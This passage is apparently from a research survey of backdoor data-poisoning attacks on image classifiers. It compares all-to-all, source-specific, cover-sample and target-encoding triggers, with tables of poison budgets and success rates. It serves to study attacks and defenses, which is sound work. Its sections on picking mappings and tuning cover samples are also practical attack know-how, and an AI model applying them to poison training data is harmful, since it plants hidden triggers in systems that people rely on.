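A network with millions of weights can easily fit the ten or even a thousand extra units that an all-to-all backdoor needs. The backdoor is harder to learn than an all-to-one backdoor because the network has to recognise the class before it can combine the class with the trigger, and it needs poison samples from every class to learn the combinations.

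Gu and colleagues' all-to-all digit networks had first-layer filters that responded only to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active if and only if the trigger was present, while the trigger left the other neurons unaffected. At that layer, then, the trigger looks like a fixed addition. Yet this network, trained with random wrong labels, misclassified over 98% of triggered signs from all three classes. A fixed shift of the logits cannot do that, because it can only move a sign to a class whose logit it raises more than the original class's, and if every class moves somewhere else, the moves eventually lead back to an earlier class. If the trigger is a fixed addition at the last convolutional layer, its interaction with the sign must arise in the fully connected layers that follow. However, the neuron evidence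 consists of average activations, so a weaker interaction could already exist in the convolutional layers.

### What the poison samples leave open

A network that can represent a source-specific backdoor may still not learn one. Suppose the only triggered images in the training set are 7s that the attacker has labeled 0. In the toy model, the network can fit these images either by raising the logit of 0 by 15, or by lowering the logit of 7 by 20 and raising the logit of 0 by 5. Both shifts give 0 a lead of 5 on a triggered 7 and leave clean images unaffected. The first shift would also turn a triggered 3 into a 0, while the second would leave it classified as a 3, but the training set contains no triggered 3s.

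The training procedure determines whether the backdoor stays source-specific or also captures other classes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, at first pushes the target's logit up and the source's logit down by nearly equal amounts. If a learner could adjust only the shift, the backdoor would become source-specific once each logit had moved by 5, and would start to capture the other digits once the target's had risen by 10. No training example penalises that further rise, although the push weakens as the loss shrinks. This would fit the partial false triggering that Tang and colleagues measured after poisoning a single class, but a real network adjusts millions of shared weights and may not follow the same path. Adding cover samples, such as a triggered 3 that keeps its label, penalises any rise of 10 or more.

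### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a learning problem permits a backdoor. They define the memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers as the number of separate sets of inputs that never occur naturally and that the family can label in any way while still classifying all natural inputs correctly. They prove that a backdoor exists exactly when this number, counted over the sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, is at least one.

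For a linear classifier whose inputs have d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s if natural data occupy only s of them, and a trigger can use an unused direction. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the natural data lie. If natural data fill a convex region and the classifier is a plane through the origin, the capacity is zero. The attack's success depends on the number of poison samples, not their share of the training set, so the poisoning rate can approach zero as the clean set grows.

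The framework has two classes and one target label, and the attacker poisons only the other class, so all-to-one and source-specific backdoors are the same. Manoj and Blum extend the result to several attacks by showing that a capacity of k allows k simultaneous backdoors, but each uses a different trigger.

The number of one-target backdoors a classifier can hold therefore does not show whether it can hold a single-trigger mapping with several targets. With two classes, the all-to-all mapping is a swap. A linear classifier cannot perform it with a trigger that adds a fixed vector, because the trigger changes every input's score by the same amount. That amount would have to be negative enough to flip the positive class and positive enough to flip the negative one. A linear classifier with a thousand spare dimensions can thus hold a thousand one-target backdoors at once but cannot hold a swap.

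### How little poison one target needs

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 mostly studies how much poison an attack needs, and it considers only one target. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) constructs an attack from a single poison sample, which carries a signal in a chosen direction and one fixed label. If the signal is strong enough, it steers the training gradient. The construction does not extend to several targets, because a single sample can show the network only one of them.

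*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a classifier that uses the trigger linearly with one that can learn a quadratic feature. In this analysis, a clean network has no quadratic unit, but poisoning creates one that fires on a strong trigger and sends the input to the target class. The trigger's contribution to the decision grows as πA² in the linear case and as πA⁴ with feature learning, where π is the poisoned fraction and A is the trigger's amplitude. In one setting, the attack success rate passed one half with roughly a tenth of the poison that the linear classifier needed. The contribution does not depend on the input's class, so the result explains why a fixed shift towards one target is easy, but it covers only all-to-one attacks.

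*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) represents the class signal and the trigger as two directions and treats the overlap between them as negligible. Under this assumption, one term it derives for the trigger direction simplifies to Aα/(B + Cα²), where α scales the trigger and A, B and C are positive constants. The term grows with α until α = √(B/C), then shrinks. The assumption is reasonable for a bright pixel in an empty corner, but it does not cover a backdoor whose output has to depend on the class signal.

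### Hyperplanes and orthogonal gradients

If a trigger replaces certain pixels with fixed values, every triggered image lies in the same flat slice of input space, made up of all images with those pixel values. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) prove that if a backdoor works on every triggered input and no other pattern activates it, this slice, which they call a hyperplane, is a single region to which the network gives the target label. They also observe that triggered inputs push the neurons involved onto one side of the ReLU, where it is linear.

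The theorem assumes one target label. Images with an all-to-all trigger lie in the same slice, but the network has to divide that slice into K regions, copying its map of ordinary images with each label shifted by one. For a source-specific backdoor, the copy differs from the original only in the source class's region. In both cases, the original map and the copy correspond to the two parallel networks described earlier.

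Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, use a similar result and add a second property, orthogonality. They treat training as two tasks in sequence, first the backdoor and then ordinary classification. To a first approximation, the later training changes the output on a triggered input by the dot product of that output's gradient with respect to the weights and the change in the weights. If these two vectors are orthogonal, the product is zero and the backdoor survives unchanged. This conclusion follows almost directly from assuming orthogonality. For training that is not exactly orthogonal, they derive an upper bound on the backdoor's error that shrinks as the two tasks' gradients overlap less.

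They check orthogonality indirectly, by measuring the angle between the average loss gradients of 1,024 clean and 1,024 triggered images, and take about 70 degrees as effectively orthogonal. For linearity, they perturb the inputs of the neurons most responsible for the backdoor and measure how well a linear regression predicts the change in output, with 1 as a perfect fit. They also tested source-specific backdoors, which they call "label-specific", for three pairs of source and target classes on CIFAR-10. (Wang, Ding and colleagues use "label specific" for attacks with several targets.)

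| Trigger | Angle, all-to-one | Angle, source-specific | Linearity, all-to-one | Linearity, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 79° | 47–50° | 0.99 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Blended pattern | 73° | 50–52° | 0.99 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Warping | 60° | 50–53° | 0.93 | 0.82–0.89 |

The all-to-one figures are for a poisoning rate of 10%. Zhang and colleagues explain the smaller angles by arguing that a source-specific backdoor uses features of the source class as part of its trigger, so it shares neurons with ordinary classification. They conclude that both orthogonality and linearity decline, but for the patch the linearity score hardly changes. The cause is also uncertain. To keep the trigger from affecting other classes, they used adversarial training, in which triggered images from those classes keep their labels, and they report that a related form of adversarial training lowers both scores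 on its own.

They did not score an all-to-all backdoor, and they define the backdoor region for a single target label. If the overlap argument holds, an all-to-all backdoor should have small angles too, since it depends on the features of every class. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still presents orthogonality and linearity as key properties of backdoor attacks in general.

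### Which task the network learns first

Zhang and colleagues base their two-stage picture on learning speed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 13 attacks. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), attack success rates were 93% to 100%, while clean accuracy was only 68% to 82%. They also trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. The attack success rate was 100% after both stages.

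An all-to-all backdoor cannot get this far ahead of the main task, because clean accuracy roughly caps its success rate. A network with 71% accuracy after 10 epochs can reach only about 71% attack success. Wang, Ding and colleagues argue informally that the model has to work out the original label before it can convert it, so they expect slower learning, particularly at low poisoning rates. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that the backdoor task grows more complex with the number of targets and need not be easier than the main one. This is a reason to expect that defenses that look for examples the network learns unusually fast will miss such attacks. None of these papers derives how much slower the learning should be.

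A source-specific backdoor has a looser limit, because the network only has to tell the source class from the rest. That should be quick for a distinctive class and slow for one that resembles others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all three triggers had their lowest success rate, 89% to 92%, when the source was class 3, the CIFAR-10 cat class, which networks often confuse with the dog class. The rates were 93% to 96% when the source was the airplane or the horse. Three pairs of classes are too few to separate the effect of the source from that of the target.

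## Poisoning experiments with several target classes

If a network has to recognise an object before it can relabel it, an all-to-all backdoor should need an accurate classifier and poison samples from every class. The first experiments easily met both conditions. Gu and colleagues used MNIST and a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which classifies digits with 99.5% accuracy without a backdoor. Their all-to-all version misclassified 0.48% of clean digits and failed to raise the label of 0.56% of triggered digits by one, a difference of about eight images in the 10,000-image test set.

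The all-to-all network had similar error rates with and without the trigger. It did worst on 9s, with an error of 0.99% in both cases, and it did slightly better on triggered 1s, 7s and 8s than on clean ones. The error rose most on 2s, from 0.29% to 0.78%. None of the 90 single-target networks had an error above 0.09% on triggered digits, so the all-to-all attack was less reliable, but only by about half a percentage point.

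These results provide little evidence about attackers who can only supply data. Gu and colleagues do not say which of their MNIST attacks needed the adjusted training settings mentioned earlier. They also treat 10% as a low share of triggered images, though on MNIST that is about 6,000 images, or 600 for each digit.

### All-to-all against all-to-one when poison is plentiful

In WaNet and the input-aware attack, the attacker also controls training and poisons about a tenth of the training images. A further fifth of the images in WaNet, and a further tenth in the input-aware attack, carry a wrong trigger and keep their correct labels. *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds results for datasets with more classes. They ran WaNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and list results on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet for LIRA and WB, two attacks in which the attacker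 has full access to the model.

The table compares each all-to-all success rate with the same attack's all-to-one success rate and with the all-to-all model's clean accuracy, which is roughly the highest success rate the all-to-all attack can reach.

| Attack and dataset | Classes | All-to-all success | Points below all-to-one | Points below clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, GTSRB | 43 | 98.31% | 0.47 | 1.08 |
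| Input-aware, MNIST | 10 | 98.47% | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Input-aware, GTSRB | 43 | 98.13% | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| WaNet, MNIST | 10 | 95.90% | 3.96 | 3.54 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.16% | 6.16 | 1.33 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.36% | 6.19 | 1.07 |
| WaNet, CelebA | 8 | 78.58% | 20.75 | 0.15 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.05% | 25.51 | 0.45 |
| WB, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 58% | 41 | 0 |
| LIRA, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 59% | 41 | −1 |

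All-to-all success rates are between half a point and 41 points below all-to-one rates, and the gap does not follow the number of classes. It is smaller for 43 kinds of traffic sign than for eight kinds of face because networks classify the signs almost perfectly and the faces badly. All-to-all success rates are within 1.4 points of clean accuracy in every case except WaNet on MNIST. Zhao and colleagues cite WaNet's all-to-all rate of about 94% on CIFAR-10 as a sign that such attacks still perform unsatisfactorily, but the unpoisoned network they report for that dataset is only 94.81% accurate.

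The MNIST exception may be due to a single poor training run. Nguyen and Tran trained eight all-to-one networks with different random warps on CIFAR-10 and found that their success rates varied by only about 0.2 points, but they don't report repeating the all-to-all attack in this way.

### Cutting the poisoning rate

Wang, Tian and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and the number of targets together, because an attacker who plants images in someone else's dataset will rarely control a tenth of it. The trigger was a 3×3 white square on CIFAR-10 images, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 network for 100 epochs. The ten-target attack used the cyclic shift. For attacks with fewer targets, the researchers assigned classes to targets at random.

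At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the all-to-one attack succeeded on 87.8% of triggered images. Every attack with two or more targets succeeded on less than 72%. The success rate fell to 50.7% with five targets and 43.8% with ten.

The ceiling cannot explain these figures, because a clean network in the same set-up is 91.7% accurate. The small number of examples for each class probably does. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 0.2% rate means about 100 poison samples. In an all-to-one attack, the network can learn the same rule from all 100. In an all-to-all attack, each class gets only about ten, and the network cannot learn how to label a triggered ship from ten triggered cats labelled as deer.

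Poisoning more images closes much of the gap. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 250 images, the same kind of attack reached 81.7% success with two targets, 78.9% with four, 74.8% with six, 74.7% with eight and 75.9% with ten. All-to-all success was 32 points higher than with 150 fewer images. Success stopped falling at six targets, so adding targets does not always make the attack harder. However, the difference between eight and ten targets is smaller than the variation between runs, and the ten-target attack used a different kind of mapping.

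### Which classes share a target, and where they go

Wang, Tian and colleagues suspected that the mappings were part of the problem. A network can easily recognise a group of cats and dogs, because the two classes already lie close together in its representation, but a group of dogs and trucks needs a more complicated boundary. The researchers also wanted distant targets, to avoid the interference described earlier.

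Their method chooses the mapping before any poisoning takes place:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate network on the clean data and averages its features over the images of each class, which gives one point per class.
2. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts these points into X groups of similar classes.
3. The attacker gives every group a different target, chosen so that the total distance between classes and their targets is as large as possible. This is a matching problem with a known exact solution, the Hungarian algorithm.

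With five targets on CIFAR-10, the method sends all four vehicle classes to dog, cats and dogs to truck, birds and deer to automobile, frogs to airplane, and horses to frog. With ten targets, it swaps the classes in pairs (airplane and dog, automobile and deer, bird and truck, cat and ship, frog and horse), which no fixed shift of the logits can do.

The next table shows how many points higher attack success was with the chosen mappings than with the random or cyclic ones, averaged over several poisoning rates.

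| Dataset | Few targets | Half as many targets as classes | As many targets as classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (X = 2) | 9.2 (X = 5) | 5.8 (X = 10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (X = 10) | 17.5 (X = 50) | 5.7 (X = 100) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 22.0 (X = 20) | 14.0 (X = 100) | 6.4 (X = 200) |

The gains were larger than average at low poisoning rates. For five targets on CIFAR-10 at a 0.2% poisoning rate, the chosen mapping reached 73.0%, compared with 50.7% for a random one. At 1%, the chosen mapping reached 87.7%. The Tiny ImageNet averages exclude the lowest rate, 0.5%, at which the network learned neither kind of mapping.

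Grouping accounts for most of the benefit when there are few targets. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, the attack lost 23.84 points with random groups but only 0.83 with random targets. With 100 targets, each class forms its own group, so grouping has no effect, and the attack lost 7.09 points with random targets. This fits the results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the full all-to-all attack gained least.

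The evidence for distance is weaker than the evidence for grouping. Wang, Tian and colleagues trained networks on 200 random two-target mappings and found a correlation of 0.514 between grouping quality and attack success. The correlation between distance and success in all-to-all attacks was 0.416, which they say is not statistically significant. The 7-point loss on CIFAR-100 is better evidence that distance matters.

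The attacker needs little knowledge of the victim for this. When the surrogate's architecture or optimizer differed from the victim's, success changed by at most 3.28 points. The type of trigger mattered more, with small patches working better than patterns blended over the whole picture. Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute this to blended patterns obscuring the features the network needs to recognise the class. In their appendix, they report about 90% success for patches "under a poisoning ratio of just 0.1%", which conflicts with the 73.0% they report at 0.2%. A ratio of 1% would fit their other results.

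An attacker who wants particular misclassifications, such as stop signs classified as speed limit signs, benefits less because an algorithm cannot be left to choose those targets. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest fixing the mappings the attacker needs and optimising the rest, but leave this for later work.

### Triggers that carry the target

Several attacks put the target class into the trigger, so the model does not need to recognise the image's original class. Zhao and colleagues' own attack, Impart, is one of them, although they present it as all-to-all. For an image of class y, the attacker uses a surrogate network to find a slight change to the pixels that makes the surrogate classify the image as the next class. The poison samples therefore follow the cyclic shift, but they share no single trigger, because each image carries traces of its own target.

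On CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 10%, Impart succeeded on 77.07% to 92.94% of triggered images, depending on the surrogate, although the victim networks classified only about 75% of clean images correctly. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 74.09% with a clean accuracy of 59.28%. A single-trigger attack could hardly exceed clean accuracy, its ceiling, by so much. Impart can because the attacker has already identified the image's class and the perturbation itself partly indicates the target. Poisoning is still necessary. When Zhao and colleagues used the perturbations alone as adversarial examples against a network they could not inspect, all-to-all success on CIFAR-100 was 2.86%.

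Marksman lets the attacker pick any target class for any image. Doan and colleagues train the trigger generator and the classifier in alternation. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 99.7% on GTSRB and 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet, where the classifier got only 57.5% of clean images right. The attacker controls training in this setup, but Doan and colleagues also froze the finished generator and used it to poison new classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The attack still succeeded at least 99.1% of the time, even when the new classifier had a different architecture.

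Doan and colleagues tested the obvious alternative, which is to give each target class its own fixed patch. At 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded on 48.7% of CIFAR-10 images, 37.6% of GTSRB images and 0.3% of Tiny ImageNet images. At 50% poisoning, all three rates were above 95%, but clean accuracy fell by more than five points on each dataset. This baseline looks unusually weak, because poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 provides about 500 poison samples per target, and Wang, Tian and colleagues needed only 100 to make an all-to-one patch succeed 87.8% of the time.

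One-to-N attacks use fewer distinct patterns. They encode the target in the brightness of one patch, so a faint patch might mean class 1 and a bright one class 2. Doan and colleagues put the limit at four targets for intensity-based designs and three for designs with a separate trigger in each colour channel. Wang, Tian and colleagues later built a One-to-N attack with up to ten targets on CIFAR-10 to compare it with their own attack under a defense.

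Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) experiment with far more classes in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*. They use ImageNet-1K, which has well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and assume the attacker can alter only part of the training data. Each target class has its own trigger, a small black-and-white grid that encodes a 30-bit code for the class. To create the codes, they compress a surrogate network's features to 30 dimensions, and each bit records whether the class lies above or below the average in one dimension. Similar classes share many bits, so poison samples for one class also help the network learn the triggers for similar classes.

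| Poison samples on ImageNet-1K | Per class | Related triggers | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |

The random triggers either work completely or hardly at all. Schneider and colleagues found that the network learned them only after about 70 epochs, once it had begun to overfit, so stopping training early would prevent the attack. At 8,000 samples the random triggers did better than the related ones, because 30 bits are too few to give every class a distinct code. When the grid was blended over the whole image, related triggers needed more poisoned samples, succeeding 0.4% of the time with 2,000 and 92.9% with 8,000, and random triggers never worked.

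With 12,000 poison samples on larger sets, related triggers succeeded 99.73% of the time for 2,000 classes, 91.75% for 4,000 and 47.31% for 6,000. The abstract mentions controlling models with up to 6,000 classes, but at that size the attack failed more often than it worked. Random triggers again showed a threshold, working almost perfectly on 2,000 classes with six poison samples per class, but not at all on 4,000 classes with three per class.

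### Random targets

Gu and colleagues' random target attack, which has no fixed mapping from true labels to target labels, used three types of traffic sign and a yellow square as the trigger. The poisoned network correctly labelled 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of signs with the trigger. An unpoisoned network correctly labelled 82.0% of signs with the yellow square, so the square alone does little to lower accuracy.

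If the network ignored the sign whenever it saw the square, it would output each label with some fixed probability, and its accuracies on the three classes would add up to about 100%. The measured accuracies were 0.8%, 0.8% and 1.9%, so the network must have recognised the sign and then output a different label. However, this does not show that random targets are easier to implant than all-to-all ones, since any wrong answer counts as a success. When the network misreads a triggered sign, a random-target attack often still succeeds, whereas an all-to-all attack usually fails.

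### How far "harder to implant" holds

How well a single trigger works with several targets depends mostly on how much of the training data the attacker can poison. On CIFAR-10, all-to-all success was 48 points below clean accuracy at a poisoning rate of 0.2% and 16 points below it at 0.5%. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, which poison 10% of the images, it was about one point below. The comparison with these two attacks is rough because they use different triggers, train for longer and let the attacker control the training. A low poisoning rate also weakens all-to-one backdoors, but less. In Wang, Tian and colleagues' experiments, all-to-one success fell from 97.4% at a 5% rate to 87.8% at 0.2%.

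The ceiling explains most of the gap that remains when there is plenty of poisoned data. It depends more on the victim's classifier than on how hard the backdoor is to implant, and a more accurate classifier would raise it. An attacker who needs a success rate above the ceiling has to use triggers that encode the target class.

The number of classes seems to matter in two indirect ways. Tasks with many classes tend to have lower clean accuracy, which limits the attack's success rate, although GTSRB is an exception. More classes also mean fewer poison samples per class at a given poisoning rate. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, a 0.5% rate leaves two or three per class, and the network did not learn the backdoor. For these attacks, the number of poison samples per class is therefore probably a better guide to difficulty than the poisoning rate. Adding a few hundred images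 to a small dataset is enough for an all-to-all backdoor that works most of the time, and a well-chosen mapping reduces the number further if the attacker does not need specific output labels.

The datasets limit how far these conclusions generalize. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so switching between them changes the number of classes, the images per class and the clean accuracy all at once. Because the dataset size is fixed, the experiments also don't show whether 100 poison samples would be as effective among a million images as among 50,000. Manoj and Blum's theory suggests that the number of poison samples matters more than their share of the training set, but it covers only a single target class.

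None of the single-trigger experiments has more than 200 classes. On ImageNet-1K, a 0.2% poisoning rate would provide only two or three poison samples per class. Schneider and colleagues' attack worked with two per class because its triggers shared parts across classes. A single trigger has no parts to share, and a network cannot infer one class's target from another's under a cyclic shift. This suggests that all-to-all backdoors would be much harder to implant at this scale, but the experiments on smaller datasets cannot confirm it.

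## Poisoning experiments with restricted source classes and cover samples

An all-to-all attacker needs poison samples from every class. An attacker who only wants triggered 7s to be classified as 0s can take all the poison samples from the 7s, which should take less work. But the traffic-sign experiments of Tang and colleagues showed that poison from one class does not produce a backdoor limited to that class.

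More poisoned images from the same class make the leak slightly worse, and poisoned images from additional classes make it much worse. Each figure below is the share of triggered images, pooled across all classes, that the network assigned to the target class, averaged over five runs.

| Poison samples | Spread over several classes (200 from each) | All from one class |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | – | 54.6% |
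| 400 | 69.6% (2 classes) | 56.7% |
| 600 | 74.9% (3 classes) | 59.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.1% (5 classes) | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 95.8% (10 classes) | 67.1% |

A tenfold increase in poison raised the share by 12.5 points when all the poison came from one class and by 41.2 points when it came from ten. With one-class poison, the trigger works on little more than half of all signs, which is too few for an all-to-one attack and far too many for a source-specific one.

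### How cover samples narrow a backdoor

Tang and colleagues' solution, the targeted contamination attack (TaCT), adds cover samples to the poison. These are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. Covers should not come from the target class, because a triggered target image with its correct label would strengthen the link between trigger and target.

A network that fits all the training data has to use the source class and the trigger together to predict the target class, because clean images of the source class rule out relying on the class alone and cover samples rule out relying on the trigger alone.

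Very few covers make a large difference. Tang and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 2%, about 800 images from a single source class, and raised the share of covers from 0.1% to 1% of the training set.

| Cover samples (share of training set) | Misclassification outside the source class | Success on the source class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 97.0% |
| 0.2% | 8.5% | 96.9% |
| 0.3% | 7.6% | 97.5% |
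| 0.4% | 6.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.6% | 4.8% | 97.0% |
| 0.7% | 4.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.8% | 4.7% | 97.2% |
| 0.9% | 4.8% | 97.5% |
| 1.0% | 4.7% | 98.0% |

Without covers, similar amounts of one-class poison sent about 60% of triggered images to the target. Adding 0.1% covers, about 40 images, lowered the rate outside the source class to 12.1%. About 360 more covers lowered it by only another seven points, with no change after 0.6%. Success on the source class was two or three points lower than in the networks without covers, even with the fewest covers, and showed no trend as more were added.

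The floor of 4.7% may mostly reflect the network's ordinary mistakes rather than false triggering. Tang and colleagues describe the rate as the share of triggered images from other classes that the network misclassifies. That may include every wrong label, and the network misclassified about 3.5% of clean signs.

It is less clear how far covers from a few classes protect the other classes. When Tang and colleagues used TaCT to test defenses, they took 400 covers from two classes, with the same ratio of covers to poison as in the last row of the table. If the networks in that row were also trained with covers from so few classes, they must have extended the exemption to about 39 classes from which they had seen no correctly labeled triggered images. The fixed-shift model described earlier would allow this, because a cover from any one class in that model also limits the trigger's effect on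 the others.

### Covers that weaken the backdoor

Covers had almost no drawback for the attacker in the traffic-sign experiment, but *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* reports a much larger one on faces. The paper mainly studies poisoned images that pass human inspection. Training software usually shrinks photographs to a fixed size, and an attacker can alter a photograph to show one person at full size and a different person after shrinking. The attack hides a picture of person A in sunglasses inside a normal-looking picture of person D, the target, so an inspector sees D's face with D's name. Covers need no disguise, because a picture of person B in sunglasses with B's name is correctly labelled.

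The source-specific test used 4,921 training images of 60 people from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. The researchers made 50 poison samples from images of one person and varied the number of cover samples.

| Cover samples | Success on the source person | False-trigger rate on other people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 75.8% | 0.6% |

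Increasing the number of cover samples from 10 to 50 reduced false triggering by 1.1 points but also reduced attack success by 21.4 points. The extra covers hurt the attack more than they helped it, and the paper concludes that the ratio of cover to poison samples needs tuning. For comparison, an all-to-one version of the attack on the same dataset succeeded 95.4% of the time with only 30 poison samples, each from a different person.

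The test set has 1,202 images, or about 20 per person, so a single photograph can change the source person's rate by five percentage points in any one network. The steady fall over four settings is unlikely to be due entirely to chance, but the exact figures are imprecise. The experiment also did not include a network trained without covers, so it does not show how much false triggering the first ten covers prevented.

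Wang, Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the conventional source-specific attack they built as a baseline for their own, which puts the same small square on poison and cover samples. On CIFAR-10, with the share of covers fixed at 10%, raising the share of poison from 10% to 60% increased both attack success and false triggering. Raising the share of covers over the same range, with the poison fixed, reduced both. They also used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, to try to make the network recognise one man as another when he wore sunglasses. With the false-trigger rate held at 0%, the baseline succeeded 48.7% of the time.

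### Different triggers for poison and covers

Wang, Gao and colleagues propose three versions of the CASSOCK attack. All three still use cover samples but change what the trigger looks like.

One version of the attack makes the trigger faint on poison samples and fully opaque on cover samples, then uses the opaque trigger at test time. The network has learned to relabel source images even when the trigger is faint, so the opaque trigger works better still. It has also learned to ignore the opaque trigger on other classes, which reduces false triggering.

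Another version builds the trigger out of features typical of the target class, such as the parts of a horse picture that most influence the prediction "horse", and blends them into the images. Wang, Gao and colleagues designed it mainly to evade defenses. Putting the same trigger in poison and cover samples would normally blur the boundaries between classes, so the attack adds a term to the training loss to keep the source and target classes apart. A data supplier could not use this version as designed, because changing the loss requires control over training. The remaining version combines the two ideas and also needs the extra loss term.

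Each cell in the table gives the success rate on the source class, followed by the false-trigger rate, averaged over six runs with different source and target classes.

| Dataset | Baseline | Faint poison, opaque covers | Target-class features | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% / 5.6% | 99.1% / 0.7% | 96.4% / 3.8% | 97.3% / 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% / 13.7% | 95.3% / 1.5% | 93.5% / 2.7% | 96.3% / 1.7% |
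| GTSRB | 93.4% / 15.1% | 95.9% / 2.3% | 94.6% / 3.5% | 96.2% / 1.9% |

The faint-poison version improved both the success rate and the false-trigger rate on all three datasets, which adjusting the proportions of poison and cover samples did not do. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of an unattacked network's. On the face dataset, the attack succeeded 86.1% of the time at a false-trigger rate of 0%, a gain of 37 points over the baseline. It also worked with other triggers on CIFAR-10, although less well. With simulated reflections, slight warping and a trigger hidden inside correctly labelled images, it succeeded 90.8% to 94.7% of the time, with false-trigger rates of 2.9% to 5.6%.

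These figures may slightly overstate how well all four attacks work. Wang, Gao and colleagues evaluated each network on 2,000 triggered images from the source class, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000 images per class, so at least half must have been repeats or come from the training set. That would affect the baseline and the new versions alike, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

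### Source-specific attacks in 2025 and 2026

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) use cover samples in what they call a "mixed label" attack. They include as many cover samples as poison samples and report that this greatly reduces false triggering.

The experiments tested detectors, and to make detection hard they used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave each attack a high success rate. These poisoning rates are a rough measure of how hard each backdoor is to implant. The Tiny ImageNet set in this comparison has only 40 classes.

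| Trigger | CIFAR-10: all-to-one | CIFAR-10: one source class | GTSRB: all-to-one | GTSRB: seven source classes | Tiny ImageNet: all-to-one | Tiny ImageNet: seven source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Chessboard pattern | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Single pixel | 0.5% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Blended pattern | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 10.0% | 14.0% |

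On CIFAR-10, restricting the source to one class required less poison for the chessboard and blended patterns but six times as much for the single pixel. On GTSRB, the attacks with seven source classes used 3 to 32 times as much poison as the all-to-one attacks, while on Tiny ImageNet the amounts differed by less than a factor of two. The figures look more like rounded settings than exact minimums, since three different triggers on GTSRB share the value 3.2%.

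Yang and colleagues used the same amount of poison with and without covers, so they evidently did not need extra poison to offset them. The covers still double the number of images the attacker has to plant. For the chessboard pattern on GTSRB, poison and covers together make up 16.2% of the training set, which is a lot for an attacker who cannot control the data source.

The weakest recent result comes from *T-Backdoor* (2026), which attacks spiking neural networks. These networks process brief pulses spread over time, and the triggers alter the timing or the rate of the pulses. The dataset was CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with a camera that registers changes in brightness. With three source classes, the attack had these results:

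| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on source classes | Attack success | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed pulses | 67.1% | 49.7% | 83.7% | 28.0% |
| Changed pulse rate | 68.2% | 54.0% | 79.0% | 41.3% |
| Jittered timing | 67.4% | 51.7% | 80.7% | 26.8% |

According to the paper, source-specific attacks of this kind need a better training method. The attack succeeds on far more source images than the network can recognise without the trigger, with false triggers as the trade-off. Some of these would occur even if the network had learned the rule perfectly. The overall accuracy in the first row implies that the network misclassifies about a quarter of the images from the other seven classes. If those mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong labels, the network would mistake 8% or 9% of all images from the seven classes for one of the three source classes and, following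 the attacker's rule, send them to the target. The remaining 19 or 20 percentage points of false triggering need some other explanation, such as mistakes that concentrate on similar classes or an imperfectly learned rule.

### Triggers made of two classes

A source-specific backdoor requires both a particular source class and an added pattern. Lin and colleagues' composite attack replaces the pattern with a second class, so the trigger consists entirely of ordinary features. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, reproduces the attack on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network classifies blends of airplane and automobile images as birds, but it should still classify an airplane or an automobile alone correctly.

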